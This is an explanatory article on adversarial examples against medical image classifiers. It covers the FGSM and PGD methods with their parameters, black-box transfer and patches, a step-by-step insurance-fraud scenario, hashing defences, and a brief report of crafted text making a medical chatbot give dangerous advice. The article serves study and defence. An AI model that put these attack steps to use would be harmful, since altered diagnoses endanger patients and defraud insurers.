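# Adversarial examples as a test of consistent output in medical AI

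## Adversarial examples and consistent output

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a machine-learning model change its output when it should not. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label with a probability. In medicine, the picture may be a chest X-ray and the label a diagnosis. Adversarial examples test whether the software's output is consistent, meaning that it gives the same answer for two images that a clinician would treat as the same.

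In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used neural network design, to recognise pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) in X-rays from a public collection. The classifier labelled 94.9% of unaltered test images correctly. The researchers then used the classifier's internals to compute a faint pattern of noise for each image and added it, changing no pixel value by more than 0.02. The altered X-rays look the same to the eye, and nothing a radiologist would look at has changed, yet the classifier reverses its diagnosis. Its accuracy over the whole test set fell to zero, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 100%.

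### The requirement, stated formally

Write x for the image, treated as a list of pixel values, and f(x) for the label that the classifier returns. Let d(x, x') be some measure of the distance between two images, and let ε, the perturbation budget, be the largest distance that the test allows. The output is consistent at x if

f(x') = f(x) for every x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε.

The definition requires the equality to hold for every x' inside the budget. A single x' that breaks it is an adversarial example, and the classifier then fails at x even if billions of other changes of the same size leave the label unchanged.

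The formula doesn't test whether an answer is correct, so a program that answered "no pneumothorax" to every image would satisfy it. Researchers therefore usually report robust accuracy, the share of all test cases that a model still gets right under attack. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) points out that computing this share exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for large networks, so testers use bounds instead. An attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors, and a mathematical guarantee gives a lower bound.

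No useful classifier can meet the consistency requirement at every conceivable image. The label has to switch somewhere between an obvious pneumothorax and an obviously healthy chest, and any image within ε of that switching point fails automatically. The requirement makes sense for images that should be far from that boundary. For those, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if images of two classes are always at least some minimum distance apart, a classifier exists that is both fully accurate and consistent within a radius set by that distance. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that classifier, and its premise is less certain in medicine, where specialists often disagree about borderline scans.

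Labels jump, whereas the scores underneath them move by degrees. This allows a graded version of the requirement. Let f now stand for the classifier's numerical score, with a positive score meaning "disease". The Lipschitz condition is

|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ L·d(x, x'),

where the constant L caps the slope of the score. If the input moves by ε, *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains, the output moves by at most L times ε. The link back to the label is short. A score of f(x) cannot reach zero until the image has moved by at least |f(x)|/L, so no adversarial example exists closer than that. Where a model gives each of several classes its own score, the leader can fall while a rival rises, and the safe distance becomes the gap between them divided by 2L.

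Trained networks tend to be much steeper than their task requires. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) estimated the Lipschitz constants for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A function needs a constant of only 0.36 to fit the data. An ordinarily trained network had an estimated constant of 13.70, and one trained with a penalty on steepness had 1.32.

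Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had earlier bounded the slope of each of the eight layers of AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, but slopes multiply as a signal passes from layer to layer, and the product of the eight is nearly 800,000. A small bound would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist nearby, but a bound this large does not show whether any do.

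### Measuring the size of a change

All of this depends on the choice of the distance d. Most of the literature uses one of two measures. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes at each pixel.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances can rank the same two changes to an image in opposite order. In an image of 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 × √50,176 = 2.24. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 under both measures. The single-pixel change is a hundred times as large as the other under ℓ∞, but less than half as large under ℓ2. An ℓ∞ budget therefore permits small changes across the whole image, while an ℓ2 budget also permits a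 large change concentrated in a few pixels.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a reason for preferring ℓ∞. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. If no pixel changes by more than the sensor or file format would discard, there is no good reason for a classifier to respond. The argument is sound for budgets of that size but weakens as ε grows. Neither distance accounts for anatomy, so shifting an X-ray sideways by a few pixels produces a large distance even though it makes no clinical difference.

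### Searching for the worst change

Attacks of this kind predate deep learning. According to a survey by the US standards institute NIST (2025), researchers had shown by 2004 that spammers could evade linear filters with small edits. The survey credits Szegedy's group and one led by Battista Biggio with independently discovering in 2013 how to find such inputs by gradient methods. Szegedy and colleagues coined the name "adversarial examples". Their procedure searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would make the network assign an image to a class they chose, and it succeeded on every sample they tried. The network classified every photograph in one randomly drawn set of altered images as "ostrich".

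That search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which can be derived in a few lines. Training a network relies on a loss, J, which grows as the output departs from the correct label. The training program computes how J changes with each of the network's weights and adjusts the weights to lower J. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how J changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to raise J. Both calculations use backpropagation.

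Call the slope at pixel i gᵢ and the change to that pixel δᵢ. For small changes the loss is roughly linear:

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d,

where d on its own now stands for the number of pixels. An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and +ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. The whole attack is then

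x' = x + ε·sign(∇J),

with ∇J standing for the full list of slopes. Every pixel with a nonzero slope moves by the full ε, including pixels that matter very little, and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a budget of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale gave a simple one-layer classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A deeper network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

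The weak point is the word "roughly". The slopes hold at x and may have changed by the time the image has moved a distance ε, so one long stride can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as built for speed and never meant to find the smallest or best change. The remedy is to take many short steps and recompute the slopes after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack:

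x(t+1) = Π[x(t) + α·sign(∇J)].

The procedure runs as follows.

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the slopes of the loss at the current image, x(t).
3. Move each pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Apply the projection Π, which puts back whatever has strayed. Under ℓ∞ it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value, and to the range between black and white.
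5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

The step size α is how far a pixel moves in one step, and the budget ε is how far it may end up from its original value. Mądry and colleagues attacked MNIST with ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 steps, and CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, α = 2 and 7 steps. The CIFAR-10 budget is on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. On the 0 to 1 scale used for MNIST, it is about 0.03, or about a tenth of the MNIST budget. The formula that Finlayson and colleagues print has ε in the place of α, although their text defines ε as the limit on the total change. Anyone who uses the formula as printed will take steps as large as the whole budget and lose much of the benefit of taking several steps.

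Longer searches find more failures. One CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attack classified 56.1% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. To test whether an even longer search would find something much worse, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which they took as evidence that PGD comes close to the worst change that any method relying on slopes can find. This is good evidence but not proof, as they acknowledged, because an isolated and far more damaging point could still exist.

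### What the attacker knows

PGD as described is a white-box attack: it needs the model's slopes, and therefore access to its internal parameters. NIST concedes that assuming this access is a very strong assumption, but explains that it helps testers find out how a system behaves against the worst possible adversary. A manufacturer testing its own product already has the parameters.

In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have access to the parameters but may still be able to submit images and see the output. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to an image and estimate the slopes from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box, such as when the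 attacker knows the network's design but not its parameters.

A black-box attacker can also avoid querying the target by building a substitute model, attacking it with full access and sending the resulting example to the target. This works because adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that an example made on one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer by splitting the MNIST training images into two halves and training separate networks on each. Altered digits made for one network raised the error of a network trained on the other half to only 5.9%, compared with about 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same alterations by roughly 40%, the second network's error rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused less than 3%. The two networks shared no training images, so the weakness cannot be just an accident of one training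 run.

Attacks also differ in aim and form. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Most PGD attacks compute a separate pattern for each image, but researchers have also built universal patterns that make a model misclassify most images. An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous image fragment. The attacker optimises it over many pictures, positions, rotations and sizes so that it works wherever it appears in the image. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that someone could fix such a patch to the lens of an eye camera without touching the hospital's computers. The patch's area limits the attack, rather than an ℓ∞ budget. A clinician would notice the patch immediately but would still read the rest of the image as before.

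### A linear example

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that changes too small to see can have large effects even in a simple linear model, and that the same mechanism operates in neural networks because designers build them largely from linear pieces.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of a scan's 50,176 pixel values by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and reports disease if the total is positive. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, so no single pixel changes the total much. One patient's scan scores +0.30, which the logistic formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts to a 57% probability of disease. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.01, each pixel can change by at most 0.01, about two and a half grey levels out of 255.

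To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. Across all 50,176 pixels, the score drops by about 0.50, from +0.30 to −0.20. The probability falls to 45% and the diagnosis flips. For a linear model, the fast gradient sign method finds exactly this change.

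Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.01, each contribution still has size 0.00001, but about half are positive and half negative, so they nearly cancel. The typical size of a sum of d independent terms with random signs grows with √d instead of d. Here √50,176 = 224, so the score typically moves by 224 × 0.00001, or about 0.002, and the probability stays at 57%.

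The worst change thus moves the score 224 times as far as typical random noise. In general, this ratio is d/√d = √d, where d is the number of pixels, so it grows with the image's resolution. The smallest worst-case change that flips this patient's label is 0.30/50.176, or about 0.006 per pixel, which is roughly one and a half grey levels. Coin-toss noise would typically have the same size of effect only if it moved each pixel by 1.34, which is more than the full range from black to white.

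Equal weights simplify the sum, but the result does not require them. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, showed that for linear classifiers under ℓ∞ the ratio is, up to a constant, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This quantity is exactly √d for equal weights and about 0.8 × √d for weights drawn at random, or about 179 for this image. If the classifier puts all its weight on one pixel, the ratio drops to 1, which means noise is as dangerous as an attacker.

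Deep networks are not linear, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved for the ℓ2 distance that when the boundary between two labels is nearly flat near the image, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to flip the label. Their measurements on working image networks matched this prediction closely. They also examined an attacker who can search only among a limited set of randomly chosen directions. With 1% of the directions available, the attacker needs a change only ten times the minimum, which may still be hard to see in a large image, so even an attacker this restricted can be dangerous.

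Szegedy and colleagues had already found the same gap with images. They added random noise to handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Three questions about consistency

"Does the software give consistent output?" can mean at least three things, and a model may do well on one and badly on another.

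Repeatability means that a system gives the same answer when the same file is submitted twice. An ordinary image classifier with fixed parameters is almost guaranteed to pass by its design, so passing reveals little, although a system that generates text by random sampling can fail. Stability under ordinary variation means that the output stays the same despite differences that arise without an attacker, such as sensor noise, another scanner or a second scan of the same patient. It is naturally measured by how often the output stays the same, and researchers use the term "probabilistic robustness" for the probability that it does so under randomly drawn changes. Stability under the worst allowed change is the formal requirement set out above, which a system fails if there is even one counterexample.

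The linear classifier always gives the same output for the same image and tolerates pixel noise, but it fails the worst-case test. Ordinary variation can also change its diagnoses. Coin-toss noise cancels because each pixel moves independently, but real scanners do not vary that way. Suppose that 60% of the weights are positive and a new machine renders every image darker by 0.05. The contributions no longer cancel, the score falls by 0.50, and the patient's diagnosis flips as it did under attack. That shift also exceeds the test's budget of 0.01, so even a classifier that passed the worst-case test might fail here. Franceschi and colleagues cover the general case, in which the gap between random and worst-case change narrows as the noise concentrates in the directions to which the classifier gives weight.

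Researchers disagree about what it means when a medical model fails the worst-case test. Finlayson and colleagues regard the failure as a security threat, because people who stand to gain from a particular diagnosis could make the model give it at will. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, add that such a model is unreliable even if nobody attacks it, because it depends on accidental patterns in the training data that a change in recording conditions might also disturb. Sceptics reply that the test reveals little about ordinary clinical use, where no one searches for the worst possible change. They think it is more useful to measure how often the output stays the same under the variation that occurs in clinics.

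## The case that adversarial examples are a security threat

Finlayson and colleagues wrote their 2018 paper to persuade security researchers, who at the time thought more about self-driving cars, to take medicine seriously too. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues then made the case to doctors and policymakers in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science* in 2019. They mainly argued that a classifier can be accurate on unaltered images and still be unsafe to rely on, because the person who supplies the image may profit from the result.

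### Why medicine might attract attackers

American insurers pay clinics according to codes for diagnoses and treatments, so a clinic's income depends on the diagnoses it submits. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Upcoding, in which a clinic bills for a more expensive service than it provided, is common. Insurers often ask for a test result before they pay, and Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start asking for a classifier's confirmation as well. Drug companies would have a similar motive to fool the software if regulators let it judge the scans in clinical trials. By one estimate, the median cancer drug earns as much as $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

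Doctors might manipulate a model's input to help a patient as well as to make money. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid painkiller, but the patient's insurer would refuse it because of a risk model's output. The doctor might add phrases to the record that change the output so that the insurer approves the drug.

Such attackers would be hard to catch if they kept to borderline cases, where specialists disagree anyway. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, cite two studies of chest X-rays. In one, agreement between readers ranged from 0.24 to 0.63, depending on the finding, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the other, radiologists reached consensus on 41.8% of cases after first reading them independently and on 96.8% after adjudication.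 An insurer that pays for one second opinion will therefore often find disagreement with honest clinics too. Adjudication would settle most cases, but it takes several specialists' time. Borderline images also need a smaller change to flip the model's output.

The case also rests on three technical premises. Radiographers position patients and set exposures by protocol, so an attack on an X-ray doesn't have to work under the changing light and angles that a doctored road sign would face. Nearly all the most successful published classifiers in medicine started from one of a few networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, so an attack designed for one classifier should be more likely to work on another. Hospital software is also slow to change, so a weakness discovered after installation could remain for years. In 2013, most hospitals still recorded diagnoses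 with the 1978 edition of the international disease codes, although its successor had appeared in 1990.

The premises about billing describe a system that already existed. The claim that people would go from manipulating billing codes to manipulating images was a forecast, and the group's experiment tested only whether the attack would work if someone tried it.

### The 2018 experiment

The pneumothorax classifier was one of three that Finlayson and colleagues built from public data. Of the other two, one was trained to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to refer to a specialist, and the other to detect melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. All three were ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers split the eye and chest images by patient, so that no patient's images appeared in both the training and test sets.

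They then ran PGD for 20 iterations with ε = 0.02, always aiming for the wrong answer. For the black-box version, they computed the noise on a second, independently trained network with the same architecture.

The researchers also made adversarial patches. A patch covers part of the picture, so a classifier might fail just because the patch hides something or adds something odd. As a control, they made patches of the same relative size from real images, choosing images that the classifier had most confidently assigned to the wrong class. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier labelled correctly.

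| Input | Eye | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |

The mere presence of a patch does not explain why the adversarial patches succeeded. On skin images, a control patch made from a piece of a real mole lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while an adversarial patch lowered it by more than 86, even when the researchers had designed it on a different network.

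Accuracy understates the damage from the control patches on X-rays. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The control patches barely changed the chest classifier's accuracy but lowered its AUC from 0.937 to 0.539. Black-box adversarial patches lowered it further, to 0.004, so the classifier scored the healthy image higher in nearly every pair.

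White-box PGD attacks succeeded consistently. The black-box results are less uniform, but they matter more for security because a fraudster will seldom have the model's parameters.

### What a black-box attacker needs

In the 2018 experiment, the substitute network had the same architecture and training data as its target. Substitutes in the other medical studies of the time were also trained on their targets' data. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested attacks without those advantages. They assumed that the attacker cannot query the target, which they considered the most realistic case in medicine.

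The researchers trained two architectures on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue. Some networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. The attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is equivalent to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For eye images, attacks on a target model pretrained on ImageNet worked much better when the substitute model was also pretrained on ImageNet. The target's AUC was 0.94 on unaltered photographs. Attacks made with a pretrained substitute lowered it to 0.00 when the two models had the same architecture and to 0.24, still far worse than guessing, when they didn't. When the substitute had started from random weights, the target's AUC fell only to 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the architecture.

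The same pattern was weaker on chest X-rays and reversed on the tissue slides, where attacks transferred better between networks that started from random weights than between networks pretrained on ImageNet. Pretraining had also not improved accuracy on those slides. Bortsova and colleagues suggest that the two results are connected, because the more a model gains from ImageNet pretraining, the more it shares with other models pretrained the same way.

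Attacks also became substantially weaker when the target and substitute had the same architecture but were trained on data from different patients, even though both sets of patients came from the same collection. A model that a company trains on private hospital data is therefore harder to attack than the 2018 figures imply.

An unusual design also makes a system harder to attack. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023), in *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, review a retinal experiment in which adversarial images from one neural network cut the accuracy of another by 45%, but cut that of a hybrid system built around individual lesions by only 0.6%. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that developers avoid relying only on standard networks and public data, and that they keep design details confidential. However, outside experts need those details to judge whether a product works.

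Adversarial examples still transfer to newer systems. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports black-box attacks on medical vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text.

### Tests on commercial products

All the classifiers in these experiments were research models. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had only just authorised the first software to make a diagnosis from images without a clinician. By December 2025 the agency had cleared 1,059 AI devices for radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. Public evidence about how such products behave under attack has not grown as quickly.

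Manufacturers have little to gain from publishing the results of attacks on their software. Zbrzezny and Grzybowski several times proposed joint attack tests to the owners of commercial eye-disease software, explaining that a successful attack would show how to improve the product, but every company declined. The researchers could have sent altered images through the ordinary customer interface, but they expected this to be expensive and easy to notice, and they could not have published the results.

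In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) chose 20 FDA-authorised devices across 13 medical fields. Working from documents, they identified the kind of algorithm behind each device and searched for published attacks on that kind of algorithm. Most of the algorithms had known weaknesses to altered inputs. The researchers say this identifies a possible risk and doesn't prove that any particular device is vulnerable. Where a manufacturer had not disclosed its algorithm, they made an informed guess. For their one practical demonstration, on software that manages blood glucose, they attacked a public model as a stand-in for the product's undisclosed one.

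Chatbots are easier for outsiders to reach than image classifiers. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reports that a security firm used crafted text to make a commercial medical chatbot give dangerous advice. The firm tested the public version, not the one in a state's prescription pilot, where the company says further checks apply. It is reasonable to infer from research models that deployed image classifiers share this weakness.

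### A fraud scenario, step by step

Finlayson and colleagues begin their skin example with the real case of a Florida dermatologist sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. Suppose an insurer tries to prevent such fraud by paying for mole removal only if a melanoma classifier confirms that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist who wants to remove a harmless mole and collect the fee would then need the classifier to give the wrong answer.

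Taking the photograph requires no special access, because the dermatologist is its legitimate source. Unlike in ordinary hacking, the attacker never has to break into the insurer's computers.

Computing the noise is harder. A clinic would get the insurer's model parameters only through a leak or an accomplice. Without them it needs a substitute model, which it could readily build by having someone train a standard network on public photographs of moles. But the skin classifier resisted transferred attacks best of the three, still labelling 37.9% of the images correctly under black-box PGD, even with a closely matched substitute. The dermatologist should expect more failures against a privately trained model, and each would mean a refused claim. Testing images on the insurer's system beforehand would help, if the system allows it, but a series of nearly identical photographs might attract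 attention.

The attacker must then add the noise to the file after the camera saves it and before the classifier reads it. A clinic can do this if it exports its own photographs, but not if its camera sends them straight to the insurer. The noise must also reach the classifier as the attacker computed it, which won't happen if the insurer's website compresses or resizes images.

Finally, the claim has to pass review. The photograph shows the right patient, and a reviewer will see the mole but not the noise. The reviewer may still overrule the software if the mole is obviously harmless, so the attacker would choose borderline ones. Finlayson and colleagues' conclusion that the fraud could go on "in perpetuity" seems too strong, because clinics usually send removed moles to a pathologist. One benign result wouldn't prove fraud, but a clinic whose "malignant" moles nearly always turned out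 to be benign would eventually stand out in the insurer's records.

A company running a drug trial would be better placed to carry out such an attack. It handles the images itself, so it could alter the scans taken after treatment and leave the earlier ones unchanged. If the scan is the trial's final measurement, there may be no later tissue sample to contradict it. The attack would work only if regulators accepted a classifier's reading as evidence and no independent party received the original files.

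### Whether anyone has done it

Researchers have not documented a real attack of this kind. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that sophisticated adversarial attacks had not yet appeared in healthcare. Four years later, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski could find no description of one in the medical literature. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) still says that an attack could "theoretically" suppress a diagnosis or trigger a false alert.

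A lack of incentive explains the absence of reported attacks better than the difficulty of detecting them does. A successful attack leaves an image that looks normal, and nobody could show that it had changed without a copy of the original, but investigators have uncovered a great deal of other medical fraud that was also concealed. In *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), Finlayson says attacks on imaging systems are not "that realistic today", because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers to approve anything. He expected this to change as such software became established.

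The answer also depends on what counts as an attack. Finlayson favours a broad definition, which counts any input crafted to influence an algorithm. By that definition, attacks are common, because clinics already adjust their billing codes to get past insurers' automated checks. One example in *Science* also comes close to the narrower definition, because the insurer's decision changes even though the patient is the same and every code is true. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, advised doctors not to bill for "metabolic syndrome" in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It recommended coding the component diseases, such as high blood pressure, instead.

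Upcoding doesn't fit as well, because it misstates what the clinic did, and a consistent model should respond differently to a different claim. Billing practices are good evidence that people will shape their data for money, but we can learn little from them about whether anyone would bother to compute noise for an image.

### Easier ways to cheat

Finlayson and colleagues argue that adversarial noise would be harder for an insurer to detect than a photograph of someone else's malignant mole, which a fraudster could submit instead. Retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer's software could compare each image with earlier ones from the same patient, or flag an image that resembles another patient's. Adversarial noise would pass both checks because it leaves the identifying features in place.

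The reply is sound, but it applies only once an insurer has such checks. In *Science*, the group describes an arms race in which fraudsters first swap images, insurers then verify identity, and noise becomes worthwhile only after that. The checks can also fail, because a new patient has no earlier images to compare, and an image that was never in the database will not match anything there.

Finlayson's FAQ gives a second reply, which is that many doctors whose conscience or fear of legal risk would stop them from submitting another patient's image might be comfortable rotating a picture slightly or choosing the most favourable of several. This is plausible, and a dermatologist can already hold the camera at any angle. But it does not help the case for computed noise, which the *Science* article itself says would amount to overt fraud. A doctor willing to commit overt fraud would have no moral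 reason to prefer adding noise to swapping images.

Fabricating an image from scratch has also become easier. In 2020, Bortsova and colleagues considered adversarial noise the likelier threat because software that adds or removes signs of disease was hard to train and might produce unrealistic results. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that neither radiologists nor AI models that read images can easily tell generated X-rays from real ones. In Radiology Business' *Both radiologists and AI struggle to identify 'deepfake' X-rays*, the study's lead author warns of lawsuits over fractures that never happened. Unlike adversarial noise, which deceives only the classifier, a fabricated fracture can deceive a doctor and a judge as well.

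Adversarial noise therefore keeps an advantage only under fairly narrow conditions. Software must make the decision, or a clinician must defer to the software. Someone must be checking that the image is authentic, since otherwise the attacker could use a swapped or fabricated image instead. And the attacker must want the image to look truthful if a person examines it later.

### Tampering with scans and the use of hashing

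Attackers outside the clinic first need access to the data, and its security has been poor. DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images, dates from before cybersecurity was a concern. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images openly accessible on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. That figure counts images that outsiders could read, which does not mean they could alter scans that a hospital will use.

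The risk extends beyond images. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that medical software often receives its data from sensors made by other companies, over connections that its manufacturer does not control. Someone who can change the data in transit can mislead the software without altering the software itself. Because manufacturers tend to assess each device separately, they may miss weaknesses that become serious only in combination.

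An intruder who can alter data could also delete a scan, swap it for another or insert a false finding. The main advantage of an adversarial example over these attacks is that a clinician who opens the image will see nothing wrong.

For all of these cases, Finlayson's group proposes hashing. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one pixel by one grey level produces a different string. The scanner would compute the hash when it captures the image and store it securely. Investigators could later compute the hash of the file that the classifier received and compare the two. A mismatch would show that the file had changed, even if the change was invisible.

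Hashing would expose both the PGD noise in the 2018 experiment and a retouched lesion. It would also expose a swapped or generated image if the stored record links the hash to the patient and the examination. By itself, hashing only detects the change, so to prevent harm the system would have to compare the hashes before the classifier's answer took effect.

Hashing images in the camera would miss anything that happens before capture. In their 2019 revision, Finlayson and colleagues note that a patch on the lens defeats the method, because the camera hashes an image that already contains the patch. An unusual camera angle, a photograph of the wrong person's mole, or the most flattering of several genuine pictures would pass for the same reason. Hashing an image also wouldn't detect false billing codes.

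Hashing also has practical difficulties. Compressing a scan or removing the patient's name from the file changes its hash, so the hospital must keep the original or record each legitimate version. In the dermatology scenario, the clinic under suspicion owns the camera, so the method works only if the clinic cannot alter the device's software or the stored hashes. The group's alternative is to have a third party process the raw images. Both solutions need common standards across hospitals, whose fragmented and slow-to-change computer systems were among the original reasons for worrying about attacks.

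### How serious its proponents think the threat is

In his FAQ, Finlayson says adversarial attacks are "nowhere close" to the biggest concern in medical machine learning. He worries more about patient data that differ from the training data, models that rely on accidental cues, discriminatory bias and overdiagnosis. He also considers attacks meant to injure patients unlikely, noting that people have known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade and few have seemed motivated to do it. But he was troubled that senior decision-makers at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in medical machine learning and generally had not heard of adversarial examples.

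He recommends asking, for each system, whether the people who send it data have different interests from the people who run it. For many systems the answer will be no, and the security argument is then weak.

The group is less settled on what the attacks show about the models themselves. In the *Science* article, Finlayson and colleagues write that adversarial noise has almost no chance of arising by accident, and that the examples therefore show that effective models can be manipulated, not that they are unreliable as such. In an FAQ published with the article, Finlayson goes further, writing that current models have failed to learn which changes should make no difference, and that this affects whether they can be trusted in safety-critical work, with or without an attacker.

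## The case that they reveal an unreliable model

Most hospitals have no reason to deceive their diagnostic software. Some researchers hold that failing a worst-case test still matters in these hospitals, because the failure exposes a weakness that ordinary testing misses. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) argues in the context of risk assessment that adversarial examples test a system under extreme conditions, even when the manufacturer can rule out malice.

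### Models with equal accuracy

In *Generalizability vs. Robustness*, Paschali, Conjeti and colleagues (2018) used adversarial attacks to compare medical models. Medical datasets are small, so a large network may partly memorise its training images, and a test set from the same collection may not show it. Experts could collect and label a more varied test set, but that takes time and money. An attack makes hard cases from images the researcher already has.

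The researchers trained three skin classifiers on half of a 1,300-image collection covering ten kinds of lesion, and tested them on the other half. They also trained three segmentation networks, which outline the structures of the brain in MRI scans. They attacked each model with adversarial examples made by several methods on independently trained models, and averaged the results. For comparison, they added random noise that left images about as similar to the originals as the adversarial ones were. The table gives accuracy for the skin models and the Dice score for the brain models, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1.

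| Model | Task | Unaltered | Random noise | Attacks (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | Skin | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.641 |
| InceptionV4 | Skin | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.633 |
| MobileNet | Skin | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.564 |
| SegNet | Brain | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 |
| U-Net | Brain | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 |
| DenseNet | Brain | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 |

U-Net and DenseNet score almost the same on unaltered scans, but DenseNet scores 0.21 higher under attack. InceptionV4 and MobileNet also score nearly the same before the attack, but MobileNet's score falls further under it. Someone choosing by test accuracy alone would have had no reason to prefer DenseNet or InceptionV4.

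Random noise would have led to the same choices, though, since DenseNet and InceptionV4 also outperformed those other models on noisy images. The attacks add the most information in the comparison of U-Net with SegNet. U-Net does much better than SegNet on noisy scans but slightly worse under attack, so it has a weakness that neither the unaltered scans nor the noisy ones exposed. The evidence is limited, because the brain dataset has only 27 scans and the researchers kept about a fifth of them for testing.

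### Cancer classifiers for CT, mammography and MRI

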